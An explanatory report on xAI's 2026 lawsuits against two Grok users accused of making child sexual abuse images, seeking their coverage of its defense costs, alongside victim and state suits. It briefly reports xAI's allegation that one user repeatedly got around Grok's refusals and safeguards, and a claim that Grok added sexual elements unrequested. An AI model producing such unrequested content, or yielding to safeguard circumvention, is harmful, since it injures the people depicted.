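# xAI's lawsuits to make Grok users pay its legal costs (2026)

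## Why was xAI facing lawsuits over images made with Grok?

xAI is the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded and that makes Grok, a chatbot which can also generate and edit images. In July 2026 the company sued two people who had used Grok, a man in South Carolina and a photographer in Arkansas. Both face criminal charges over child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they allegedly made with it. CSAM means sexual images of real children, including ordinary photographs that someone has altered with AI. xAI wants the two men to cover the money it spends defending itself against the people depicted. It filed one of the two suits on July 14, and Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, described it as one of the first that a technology company has brought against users over explicit AI content.

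By that date xAI was already a defendant in New York, California, Maryland and London. Three US states have sued since.

### Grok and its owners

*Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Musk launched Grok in 2023 and distributes it through X, formerly Twitter. People can also use Grok through its own app and website. Both xAI, which makes the image tool, and X, where many of the images spread, now belong to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

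Musk folded xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, as KQED reported in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. On October 4 he announced another change, to SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) links this change to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". All of these names refer to one business, and most of the people suing it still call it xAI.

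### How image editing opened up

X added Grok to its social network in December 2024, at first for premium subscribers. A subscriber could tag Grok in a post, ask it to edit a picture, and get the result as a public reply, KQED reports. In August 2025 xAI added "Spicy Mode", which TechSpot describes as designed for sexual content. In December 2025 xAI made image generation and editing available to everyone on X. The feature for altering real photographs launched on December 29, according to The Independent.

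Large numbers of sexual deepfakes followed. These were realistic images of real people, made or altered with AI without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other governments opened investigations.

xAI tightened the tool in two steps. On January 8 or 9 (accounts differ by a day) it limited image generation on X to paying users. On January 14 it went further: Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. X also promised to block the generation of such pictures in places where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The separate app and website were the gap. The European nonprofit AI Forensics found people still getting sexualized images of real individuals through them, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and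 Elon Musk’s ex*.

In those weeks, the company publicly blamed users. An X spokesperson warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", TechSpot reported. Musk wrote on January 14 that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok, and implied that users were mainly responsible for what it produced, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. The consequences X listed in January were deleted posts, suspended accounts and cooperation with the police, and a demand for money from users followed six months later.

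### How many images there were

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Plaintiffs' lawyers and reporters repeatedly cite this estimate.

The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made on X in that period, and sorted the sample with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 images (65%) as sexualized, including 101 (about 0.5% of the sample) that likely showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center then scaled both shares up to the full 4.6 million.

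The sample was so large that sampling error barely affects the 3 million estimate. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes the software made in judging age would add to the uncertainty. The Center also did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news noted in *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so some of the 3 million images may show adults who had agreed to it. The estimate covers all sexualized images, and the number of victims or of illegal images could be much lower.

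Two other counts support this finding. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized imagery of women. AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. It also found that 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that figure includes nonsexual images, so it can't be compared with the Center's 0.5%. Although their definitions differ, all three groups found that between four and seven in ten images were of this kind, which makes the scale hard to dispute.

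### The suits by people depicted

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in mid-January (on the 14th according to CNN, the 15th according to Bloomberg Law). She accuses the company of harassment. She says Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that xAI failed to take the results down after she asked both publicly and privately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). xAI sued her back almost immediately, arguing that its terms require her to bring such disputes in Texas. In August, in the latest reported step, xAI asked a Texas federal court to let its suit continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

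On January 23, a woman using the name Jane Doe filed a proposed class action in the federal court in San Jose, California. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, if a judge allows it. She argues that Grok lacked safeguards. She alleges in her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026), that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it. The case now has four plaintiffs, all under pseudonyms. Three are X users who say that Grok altered pictures of them in the first days of January. The fourth, who does not appear to be an X user, alleges that someone used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X.

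This case has had the most rulings. In July, Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI then asked the court to pause the case until related criminal proceedings ended and to transfer it to Texas. Pitts refused both requests on September 28, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, so the case continues in California.

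Three teenagers from Tennessee filed a separate class action in the same San Jose courthouse on March 16. They are suing under California law and two federal statutes: Masha's Law, which lets victims of CSAM sue for damages, and the Trafficking Victims Protection Act. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood pictures Grok turned into sexual images, a group they estimate includes thousands of people. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser say that a man police have since arrested made the images with a phone app that used xAI's technology, and that xAI earns money by licensing Grok to such apps.

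On July 14, the same day that xAI sued a user, the plaintiffs amended their complaint. Two women joined, one in Wyoming and one in Wisconsin, and the plaintiffs added a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. They now say that the app in the Tennessee case relied on Stability AI's tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The plaintiffs will therefore have to prove how much of the harm to the three teenagers traces back to Grok. The five plaintiffs accuse the two companies of producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective product design and creating a public nuisance. They ask for money and better safeguards.

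Federal law requires internet companies to report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. In the amended complaint, the plaintiffs also say that xAI sent NCMEC a single tip about the man who had altered the Wyoming woman's childhood photograph, left out the images, and did not provide his IP address even after officials had asked several times. xAI did not respond to Michigan Public's questions about this. If a court accepted the plaintiffs' account, it would hurt xAI, which presents itself as an ally of the police against its own abusive users. The amendment is the latest reported step in the case.

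Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, sued xAI on different grounds, privacy and data protection. She filed her claim in the High Court in London in June and set it out in detail in July. She alleges that xAI misused her private information and broke the UK's data protection rules, and that it is responsible for the data protection breach because it decided how Grok was designed, trained and instructed. She wants damages and an order making xAI delete the images and permanently stop Grok from producing more of her. She also says that a video Grok made of her had elements no user had asked for, which bears directly on who is to blame. xAI had not filed a defense when JURIST published *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images*.

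In August a survivor of childhood sexual abuse brought another class action in the federal court for Northern California, again under Masha's Law. She mainly alleges that xAI trained Grok on real recordings of abuse, including recordings of her own abuse. Part of the evidence CyberScoop describes is the inference that Grok probably learned from CSAM posted on X, because X's terms let xAI train on whatever people post there. She also alleges that Grok has generated new images of her. CyberScoop got no comment from xAI, and its report of the filing is the most recent news of the case.

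Families in Arkansas have sued xAI too, over images that the photographer allegedly made.

### The suits by governments

Baltimore sued xAI in a Maryland court on March 24, the largest city to do so. Virginia and Oregon followed on November 23 and New Mexico on December 1. All four rely on consumer protection law, which lets a government sue without building its case around one injured person. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the Musk companies misled the public by claiming to have safeguards that they had not put in place or did not enforce. He cites X's January announcement as an example, because people could still make the images in the separate app and on the website. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Jones wrote in the complaint, filed in a state court in Richmond.

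Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, plus whatever the companies earned from the conduct, as Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Oregon's request is similar. The total would depend mostly on the number of violations, which would be decided at trial. At $2,500 each, a thousand violations would cost the companies $2.5 million, and a million would cost them $2.5 billion.

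New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed an 83-page complaint (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). He asks the court in Santa Fe for $5,000 per willful violation and for the defendants' profits. He names Musk personally and alleges that employees, testers and users had all warned the defendants that Grok was prone to producing CSAM. He also objects that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*). The three state cases are only days or weeks old, and their claims have not yet been tested in court.

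xAI's answer to Virginia and Oregon was that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that the people who try to make such material should face prosecution.

### Who pays for a lawsuit

A company in this position can face defense costs, damages and penalties. Defense costs cover its lawyers, expert witnesses and the collection of documents. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so a company can spend a large sum on its defense even if it wins every case. Damages go to the person who sued, if that person wins. Penalties of the kind Virginia wants go to the state.

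The terms of service are the contract that a user accepts when opening an account, typically by clicking a button. Such contracts often contain an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses if an outsider sues. Suppose a man rents a van under a contract with this clause and hits a cyclist, who sues the rental company. The company can then ask him to pay what the lawsuit cost it. The clause does not bind the cyclist, because she never signed the contract. In xAI's case, xAI is the rental company, the user is the driver, and the person in the image is the cyclist. Whether xAI's clause covers these costs is a separate legal question.

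SpaceX warned investors in its stock market prospectus that inquiries into sexually abusive AI images could expose it to lawsuits and liability, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). As of December 2025, it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could stem from complaints about Grok's images, according to a news article that traeai reposted. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary, goes further and ties the whole reserve to Grok.

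Only some of these lawsuits involve a user whom xAI could ask to pay its legal costs. The clearest example is a case in which one identifiable person allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of someone who then sued xAI. The Wyoming woman's claim began that way, though the man in her case has died. The Tennessee claims fit less well, because someone who used another company's app may never have accepted xAI's terms. The states are suing over xAI's own design choices and public statements, and the August plaintiff is suing mainly over how xAI trained Grok, so no single user caused the costs of those cases.

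## What was reported in August 2026, and how many users had xAI sued?

At the end of August 2026, xAI had still sued only two users over alleged CSAM, and no third suit of this kind has appeared in news coverage through early December. In August, Politico, an American political news outlet, published an article that treated the two suits as one legal strategy.

### What Politico reported

On August 28, the Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) published *xAI требует от пользователей Grok оплатить судебные расходы, пишет Politico* (2026), the most detailed retelling of Politico's article. The headline means "xAI demands that Grok users pay its court costs, Politico writes".

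According to Prime, Politico described xAI's "unusual and aggressive strategy" for fending off lawsuits over CSAM allegedly made with Grok. xAI had sued two users for breaking its terms of service. It wanted them to pay "all reasonable expenses" of defending itself against the alleged victims' claims and to compensate it for "reputational harm". The quoted phrases were translated from English into Russian and back, so Politico's exact words may differ slightly.

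Politico identified both men. In late July, xAI sued the Arkansas photographer, who faces more than 100 criminal charges and denies guilt. About two weeks earlier, it had brought a similar suit against the South Carolina man, who is charged with sexually exploiting a minor. Politico added that companies very rarely sue users for breaking their terms, even when the user is accused of a crime. It also noted that xAI was a defendant in several cases over sexual images made with Grok.

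Much of this was already public. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, which covers only the South Carolina case, mentions that xAI wanted the man to cover its losses if any of his alleged victims pursued claims against the company. But the demand was easy to miss in July. Maruf, for example, wrote that xAI was seeking unspecified damages and a declaration that the man had broken its terms, and did not mention defense costs.

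Going by Prime's summary, Politico added the connection between the two cases. xAI filed two similar suits about two weeks apart, and in both it asked the user to pay for its defense. Together they look more like a policy than a reaction to one man's alleged conduct.

### How the story changed in Greek and Russian

The Greek news site Madata.GR published its own version on the same day, 27 minutes before Prime. *Η xAI του Έλον Μασκ μηνύει χρήστες του Grok για deepfakes* ("Elon Musk's xAI sues Grok users over deepfakes", 2026) credits another Greek site, topontiki.gr, and does not mention Politico.

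Madata kept the central point, that xAI was asking users to pay for its legal defense, but left out the number of users, the photographer, and the claim about reputation. It said the South Carolina man was "among" the users xAI had sued, so a reader could easily think there were many more.

Two other details in the Greek version are misleading. Madata wrote that xAI was taking users to court rather than only suspending accounts or strengthening its filters. xAI filed the lawsuits in addition to taking such measures. It had tightened Grok's image tools in January, and it says it has suspended tens of thousands of accounts this year. The headline also uses a Greek verb that strictly means filing a criminal complaint, though people often use it loosely for any lawsuit. Both of xAI's cases are civil suits, and the criminal charges against the two men are separate. Madata used the correct word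 for a civil suit later in the article.

Prime's version is more precise. It has the right number of users and the approximate dates, and it reports the photographer's denial. I would trust it over Madata's on any point where they differ, but it has three weak spots:

- **Who owns X.** Prime called xAI the parent company of X. In fact, SpaceX owns both. The omission matters because Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX itself in November, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.
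- **Which contract the men allegedly broke.** In the passage that Prime quotes from Politico, the men broke the terms of X. But in the part of the South Carolina complaint that Maruf quotes, xAI accuses the man of breaching "the xAI Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". X and xAI have separate terms, and a person can use Grok without going through X.
- **What counts as an expense.** Prime listed reputational harm as if it were one of the costs of defending a lawsuit. It is a different kind of loss. A company can add up its lawyers' bills, but it would have to prove separately that one user damaged its reputation, and by how much.

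Neither outlet claimed outright that xAI was suing users in large numbers. That impression comes mostly from headlines that used the plural "users", which appeared well before August. In July, the A.V. Club ran the headline *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM* on an article about a suit against one man.

Other coverage understated the number of users xAI had sued. On August 24, *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (gen-ai.news, 2026) said that xAI had taken the unusual step of suing "one of its own users", the photographer, although xAI had sued the South Carolina man a month earlier.

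On July 16, an earlier Russian report by the trade site Sostav.ru, *xAI подала в суд на пользователя за создание запрещенных дипфейков* (2026), correctly described one suit against one user. It reported that xAI wanted damages and a ban on the man's further use of the service, but it did not mention the demand for defense costs. Someone who read only the Russian coverage would have first learned of that demand from Prime's article six weeks later.

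### Two suits, both from July

xAI's suits against users drew new attention in August, but there were no new ones. The South Carolina case had made international news within two days of its filing on July 14, while the photographer's case took longer. On August 24, gen-ai.news summarized an article about it in PetaPixel, a photography news site. *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (Schonauer, 2026) was still relaying the same article on August 28, when the suit was about a month old.

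The new filings in August came from people suing xAI. *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* (Chen, 2026) reported on August 17 that another woman had joined a case over images allegedly made from her childhood photographs. The survivor who accuses xAI of training Grok on recordings of abuse also sued that month.

xAI has brought other lawsuits connected with sexual images this year, and it is easy to confuse them with the user suits. The table lists four cases in which xAI is the one suing.

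| Filed in 2026 | Whom xAI sued | What the suit is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 15 | Ashley St. Clair | Suing xAI in New York when its terms require Texas |
| July 14 | The South Carolina man | CSAM and other sexual images he allegedly made with Grok |
| July 27 | The state of Minnesota | A state law against "nudification" tools |
| Late July | The Arkansas photographer | CSAM he allegedly made with Grok |

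The Minnesota case is a challenge to a state law and does not involve a user. The law is the first in the US to ban websites and apps from offering technology that "nudifies" people in pictures. xAI challenged it in federal court days before it was due to take effect on August 1, according to Ortutay (2026).

St. Clair is harder to classify. NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company* reports that xAI also sued her for allegedly breaking its user agreement, so on a literal reading it has sued three users. In April, she asked the Texas court to dismiss the case, calling it "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

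But the count of two leaves out St. Clair because xAI does not accuse her of making any images. She says Grok harmed her, while the two men allegedly used it to harm others. Her case still shows that xAI was willing to sue over its terms of service six months before it sued either man.

The count could be missing one or two suits, but I would be surprised if xAI had filed dozens without anyone noticing, since the first one drew so much coverage. American court filings are generally public, but reporters do not read all of them. The photographer's case got little attention for weeks, even though he was well known locally and his arrest had made the news. A complete search of the federal court dockets would be better evidence than news coverage.

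A company can also send a user a letter demanding payment and sue only if the user refuses. Such letters are private unless someone publishes them, so xAI may have asked more users to pay than it has sued.

### Two suits and 52,222 suspended accounts

In the South Carolina complaint, dated July 14, xAI wrote that it had enforced its rules in 2026 by suspending 52,222 accounts and making 73,604 reports to NCMEC, and that at least 244 arrests had resulted. That is roughly 270 suspended accounts a day over about six and a half months.

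xAI presented lawsuits as a further step beyond these measures. "When necessary", it wrote, it "will pursue civil accountability against bad actors who abuse its tool", in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). This is the closest thing to an announcement of a wider campaign, and it commits the company to very little, because xAI decides when a lawsuit is necessary.

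Two lawsuits amount to about one for every 26,000 suspended accounts, but that ratio exaggerates how selective xAI has been. One person can hold several accounts, as xAI alleges the South Carolina man did. The complaint, as quoted, also does not break down the 52,222 suspensions by offense, so some may have been for violations unrelated to children. And xAI may not know who was behind every account it suspended.

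The 244 arrests are a better comparison, because once the police have arrested someone, there is usually a name, an address and some evidence, which is most of what a company needs to sue. xAI has sued about one person for every 120 arrests it takes credit for. This ratio is still rough, because NCMEC also passes reports to police in other countries, where an American company would find it harder to sue, and some of the people arrested may have little money to recover.

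xAI has sued very few of the people it could plausibly have sued. Both defendants had already been arrested, the South Carolina man in February and the photographer in June. My guess is that xAI chose cases where police had already identified the user and where victims had made claims or seemed likely to, but two cases are too few to be confident. xAI may also be waiting to see how the courts treat these suits before it files more.

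The figures come from xAI, which had an interest in showing a court that it takes abuse seriously. They measure activity more than results. There was about one arrest for every 300 reports, but the other reports weren't necessarily useless, because an investigation can take many months and several reports can concern the same suspect. The large number of reports also doesn't show that they were good, and the Wyoming woman suing xAI alleges that the one in her case was not.

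### Were these the first suits of their kind?

News outlets disagreed about whether the South Carolina suit was the first of its kind. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) called it one of the first suits by an AI company against a user over explicit material, and PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) called it one of the first over misuse in general. Tech Brew thought it was probably the first time an AI lab had sued a user over how they used its product. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, called it the first such case.

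Two earlier lawsuits are worth comparing with it, one by Microsoft and one by Meta.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that three of them ran a service that used stolen customer credentials to get into Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, and that the other seven used the three's service to make harmful content. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the group's tools had produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft asked for damages and a court order to stop the scheme, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group used.

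That was 19 months before xAI's first suit over images, so xAI was not the first company to sue people for making sexual deepfakes with its AI. It may still have been the first to sue a user, if "user" means someone with their own account. Microsoft's case was mainly about hacking, and its defendants had allegedly broken in with other people's credentials. The South Carolina man allegedly opened his own xAI accounts and then broke the rules he had agreed to.

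Meta's case is less similar to xAI's. In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong. The apps use AI to make sexual images of people from ordinary photographs. Joy Timeline had been advertising them on Facebook and Instagram and, according to Meta, kept evading its ad review after Meta had removed earlier ads. Meta asked the court to stop the company from advertising the apps on its platforms. Like the users xAI sued, Joy Timeline was a customer that allegedly broke the company's rules, but it was a business buying ads, and the images did not come from Meta's AI.

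"One of the first" is therefore a fair description of xAI's suits, and "the first" is defensible only on a narrow definition. It is more unusual that xAI asked the two men to pay for its defense against claims by the people in the pictures. Neither Microsoft nor Meta described such a demand when announcing its lawsuit. Each mainly wanted to stop an operation that was still running, whereas the police had already arrested both men when xAI sued.

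## What does xAI want from the South Carolina user?

The South Carolina man is Terry Wayne Harwood, 67. xAI wants a federal court in Texas to rule that he broke its terms of service, order him to pay damages, and ban him from Grok permanently. It also wants him to cover its defense costs if anyone he allegedly depicted later sues the company.

### The criminal case

Investigators arrested Harwood on February 26, 2026, and the state announced the arrest on March 9, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026).

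Harwood faces eight felony counts: three of sexual exploitation of a minor in the second degree and five in the third degree. Each carries up to ten years in prison, for a maximum of 80. Investigators say he possessed and distributed CSAM, but the attorney general stressed that the law presumes him innocent. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* presents the alleged distribution as fact.

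The attorney general announced three other arrests at the same time, but the four cases are unrelated. Maruf wrote that police had arrested Harwood "along with three other men", which could wrongly suggest that the four had acted together.

Tips to NCMEC led investigators to Harwood. The attorney general did not say who sent them. xAI may have, but other internet companies also send tips to NCMEC.

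The announcement also does not mention Grok or AI. PetaPixel wrote that police had arrested Harwood on charges of creating sexual images of minors, but the attorney general described charges of possessing and distributing them. The detailed account of what he allegedly did with Grok comes from xAI, and it is unclear how much the images in its lawsuit overlap with the files in the criminal case.

The two cases could therefore end differently. A conviction for possessing other files would not prove xAI's claims. xAI could still win after an acquittal, because it only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, while prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

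The attorney general's office is prosecuting the case. News reports do not mention how Harwood has pleaded. On August 28, Prime still described him as accused, and no report of a trial or conviction had appeared by early December.

### What xAI accuses him of

xAI's complaint is 12 pages long and opens with a screenshot of Musk's January warning to users, according to Tech Brew. The company alleges that Harwood had two xAI accounts and used them from December 8, 2025 to February 18, 2026. In those ten weeks, it says, he uploaded ordinary photographs of numerous real adults and children and asked Grok for sexual images and videos of them. xAI says that Grok refused on "numerous occasions", as Engadget reports, and accuses him of deliberately getting around its safeguards to obtain the rest. It also says he opened the accounts under false identities, according to Stanciuc.

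The dates are awkward for xAI because it alleges that Harwood kept using Grok this way for five weeks after the new limits of January 14. But those limits applied to X, and xAI accuses Harwood of misusing accounts with xAI itself. The alleged activity stopped eight days before his arrest. It is unclear when xAI first noticed the accounts or whether it had closed them by then. If it knew early and left them open, Harwood could argue that the company let some of the harm happen.

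### The claim for breach of contract

xAI's case rests on contract law. To win a claim like this in Texas, a company generally has to show that a valid contract existed, that it kept its own side of the bargain, that the other person broke the contract, and that it suffered a loss as a result.

The contract consists of xAI's terms of service and a separate acceptable use policy. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, xAI alleges two main breaches. It says Harwood made sexual images of people without their consent, although the terms forbid using Grok to violate someone's privacy or right of publicity (the right to control commercial use of one's own likeness). It also says he made CSAM, although the terms forbid sexualizing or exploiting children. The acceptable use policy also bans "nudifying" real people. If xAI can prove that Harwood did this, he almost certainly broke these rules.

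The loss is harder to show. Reuters quotes xAI as saying that Harwood exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage". A legal risk may never become a loss, and Grok's reputation had also suffered badly by mid-January for reasons unrelated to him. xAI could probably calculate the cost of the staff time it spent investigating his accounts, but that is unlikely to be a large sum.

### What the court could order

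xAI asks for four things, which it lists in a paragraph of the complaint that a reader quoted in the comments below Techdirt's article: a declaration, enforcement of the indemnity clause, an injunction, and damages including its lawyers' fees.

The declaration would be a formal ruling that Harwood broke the terms of service and the acceptable use policy. By itself it would cost him nothing, but it would help xAI use the indemnity clause, because breaking the terms is one of the grounds for liability under that clause. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk’s xAI is trying to sue its way out* (2026) reported that xAI also pointed to the case in its complaint against Minnesota on July 27, less than two weeks after suing Harwood.

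Damages for breach would compensate xAI for harm it has already suffered. The company has not named an amount, but it presumably values its whole case at more than $75,000, because a federal court can ordinarily hear a contract dispute between parties from different states only if more than that is at stake.

xAI also wants Harwood to pay the lawyers who are suing him. This is a fairly ordinary request, since Texas law often lets a company that wins damages for breach of contract recover its fees too. It is separate from the demand for defense costs. If xAI got everything it asked for, Harwood could end up paying for one set of lawyers to sue him and another to fight the people he allegedly harmed.

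The injunction would permanently bar him from opening an xAI account or using Grok. xAI can suspend accounts without a court order, but a suspension does little to stop someone from signing up again under another name. Anyone who disobeys an injunction risks a fine or jail for contempt of court. The ban is the easiest of the four requests to justify, though it would probably make little practical difference to a man who already faces a possible prison sentence.

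### What the indemnity clause covers

Under the clause, the user promises to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" xAI. In contracts like this, a duty to defend usually means paying the company's lawyers during a case, even if the claim against the company turns out to be baseless. A duty to indemnify means covering what the company finally has to pay, and xAI's clause expressly includes damages. If a woman sued xAI over images that Harwood had made of her and won $1 million, the clause as written would let xAI ask him for the $1 million as well as its lawyers' bill.

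The specific order xAI has requested is narrower. It would require Harwood to pay xAI's reasonable expenses of defending itself "in any legal action filed by a victim of Defendant's conduct", according to PetaPixel, but not the money a victim might win. However, xAI has also asked the court to enforce the clause in general, which could make him responsible for both.

The clause applies far beyond cases like Harwood's, because it covers any cost "in any way related to" a person's use of Grok, even if that person broke no rule. Someone who made a mocking but lawful picture of a celebrity with Grok could owe xAI money if the celebrity sued and lost. The clause also protects xAI's affiliates, officers and employees, so it probably covers X and Musk personally. Techdirt objected to this breadth and asked whether Musk could now sue people for violating any part of the terms.

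In the complaint, xAI calls the clause "clear and conspicuous". Whether it binds users is in dispute. In August, a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

### Paying for lawsuits that nobody has filed

A company normally uses an indemnity clause after someone has sued it, but xAI went to court before it had any costs to bill Harwood for. A week after the filing, Techdirt found no indication that anyone Harwood allegedly depicted had taken legal action against xAI, and coverage since then has not linked any of the victim suits to him. Politico's phrase about defending against the alleged victims' claims, as Prime relayed it, could suggest that such claims already exist, but xAI is asking that Harwood pay if someone sues.

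This creates a problem for xAI, because federal courts can only decide actual disputes. A judge cannot order Harwood to reimburse expenses that xAI has not yet incurred. The most xAI could get now is a ruling that he must pay if those expenses arise. Judges can sometimes rule in advance, but they are often reluctant to do so for an indemnity clause, because they don't yet know who will sue the company or what for. For example, a woman might sue xAI only over its decision to release Grok without better safeguards, and Harwood would then have a stronger argument that he should not bear the whole cost.

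xAI can reply that the danger is real. It is already fighting several suits over sexual images made with Grok, and it says Harwood altered pictures of numerous people. The threat could also last for a very long time. Federal law sets no deadline for suing under Masha's Law, the statute that several of xAI's opponents rely on, so a child whose picture someone altered in 2026 could still bring a case decades later. An open-ended ruling in xAI's favor could follow Harwood for the rest of his life.

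xAI probably does not expect to recover much money. Defending one serious federal lawsuit through trial can cost more than a million dollars, which few individuals could pay, and Harwood may also have to pay for a criminal defense. Techdirt suspected that xAI mainly wanted to present itself as taking a stand against this kind of abuse. That is a guess, but it fits a demand with so little immediate value.

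### What has happened in court since July

xAI filed the case in the Wichita Falls division of the Northern District of Texas, and it went straight to Judge Reed O'Connor, whom Techdirt calls Musk's "favorite judge". O'Connor is also handling xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair, according to Law360.

Stanciuc reported that, two days after the filing, Harwood had not publicly responded. No later report mentions xAI formally delivering the complaint to him, an answer from him, or any ruling by O'Connor, though some of this may have happened without being reported. Under the federal rules, xAI had 90 days, until October 12, to deliver the complaint, unless the judge gave it longer. Harwood would then normally have had 21 days to answer. By December he had probably either responded or missed his deadline, unless the court had extended the schedule or paused the case.

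Answering would be risky for him because prosecutors could use anything he admitted in the civil case. He can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him, but in a civil case the judge or jury may count that silence against him. Defendants in this position often ask the court to pause the civil case until the criminal case is over. xAI would find it awkward to object, because it asked for the same kind of pause in San Jose, where it is the defendant.

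Harwood might also not respond to the suit. He has a lawyer in the criminal case, but people have no general right to a free lawyer when a company sues them. Corey Quinn, a commenter on Techdirt's article, suspects that xAI is counting on this. If Harwood didn't respond, xAI could ask for a default judgment, which would let it win without anyone having argued that the indemnity clause is unenforceable against an ordinary consumer.

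Quinn's theory is plausible, but a default would not automatically give xAI everything it wants. O'Connor would treat the company's factual allegations as admitted. He would still have to decide whether those facts legally entitle xAI to what it seeks, and xAI would still have to prove the amount of any damages. Other judges would have little reason to follow a ruling on the clause if they knew only one side had argued the question.

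## What happened in the Arkansas case?

The second user xAI sued is Russell Bloodworth, a 43-year-old photographer in Bentonville, Arkansas, who took pictures of local families and children. Prosecutors accuse him of using Grok to turn clients' photographs into CSAM, and he has pleaded not guilty. A family had almost certainly sued xAI before xAI sued Bloodworth, so there was an existing case for him to pay for, unlike in South Carolina, where xAI asked Harwood to pay for lawsuits that nobody had filed. By mid-August the family's law firm had filed three more lawsuits.

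### The tip and the arrest

On June 8, 2026, Bentonville police received a tip that someone was making CSAM with Grok. They linked the account to Bloodworth, searched his home on June 10 and arrested him, according to ThreatCluster's *Photographer Arrested for Generating CSAM Using AI*, a machine-written summary of local news. He was held in the Benton County jail to await a bond hearing. Police asked his clients to come forward if they suspected he had misused their pictures.

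It is unclear who sent the tip, but xAI or X is the most likely source because few others could see what a Grok account was producing. The tip was good enough for police to find a suspect within two days. If xAI sent it, that would help the company answer the Wyoming woman's criticism of its reporting.

Even if the tip was useful, it could have come late. *Incident 1619* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, dates the Arkansas incident to April 22, citing a paragraph of the first family's complaint. If that date is right, the alleged conduct occurred more than three months after X announced its January limits and nearly seven weeks before the police heard about it.

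Accounts also differ on how much material police found. Police reported about 1,700 images and videos on Bloodworth's phone, many apparently altered with Grok, according to ThreatCluster's *Photographer Charged with Creating Deepfake Child Porn in Arkansas* (2026). Potts Law Firm (2026), which now represents the families, wrote on July 16 of "thousands of AI-generated images". Police gave a lower figure and did not attribute every file to AI. The difference matters in the suits against xAI because the company will argue that it can't be responsible for files Grok did not make.

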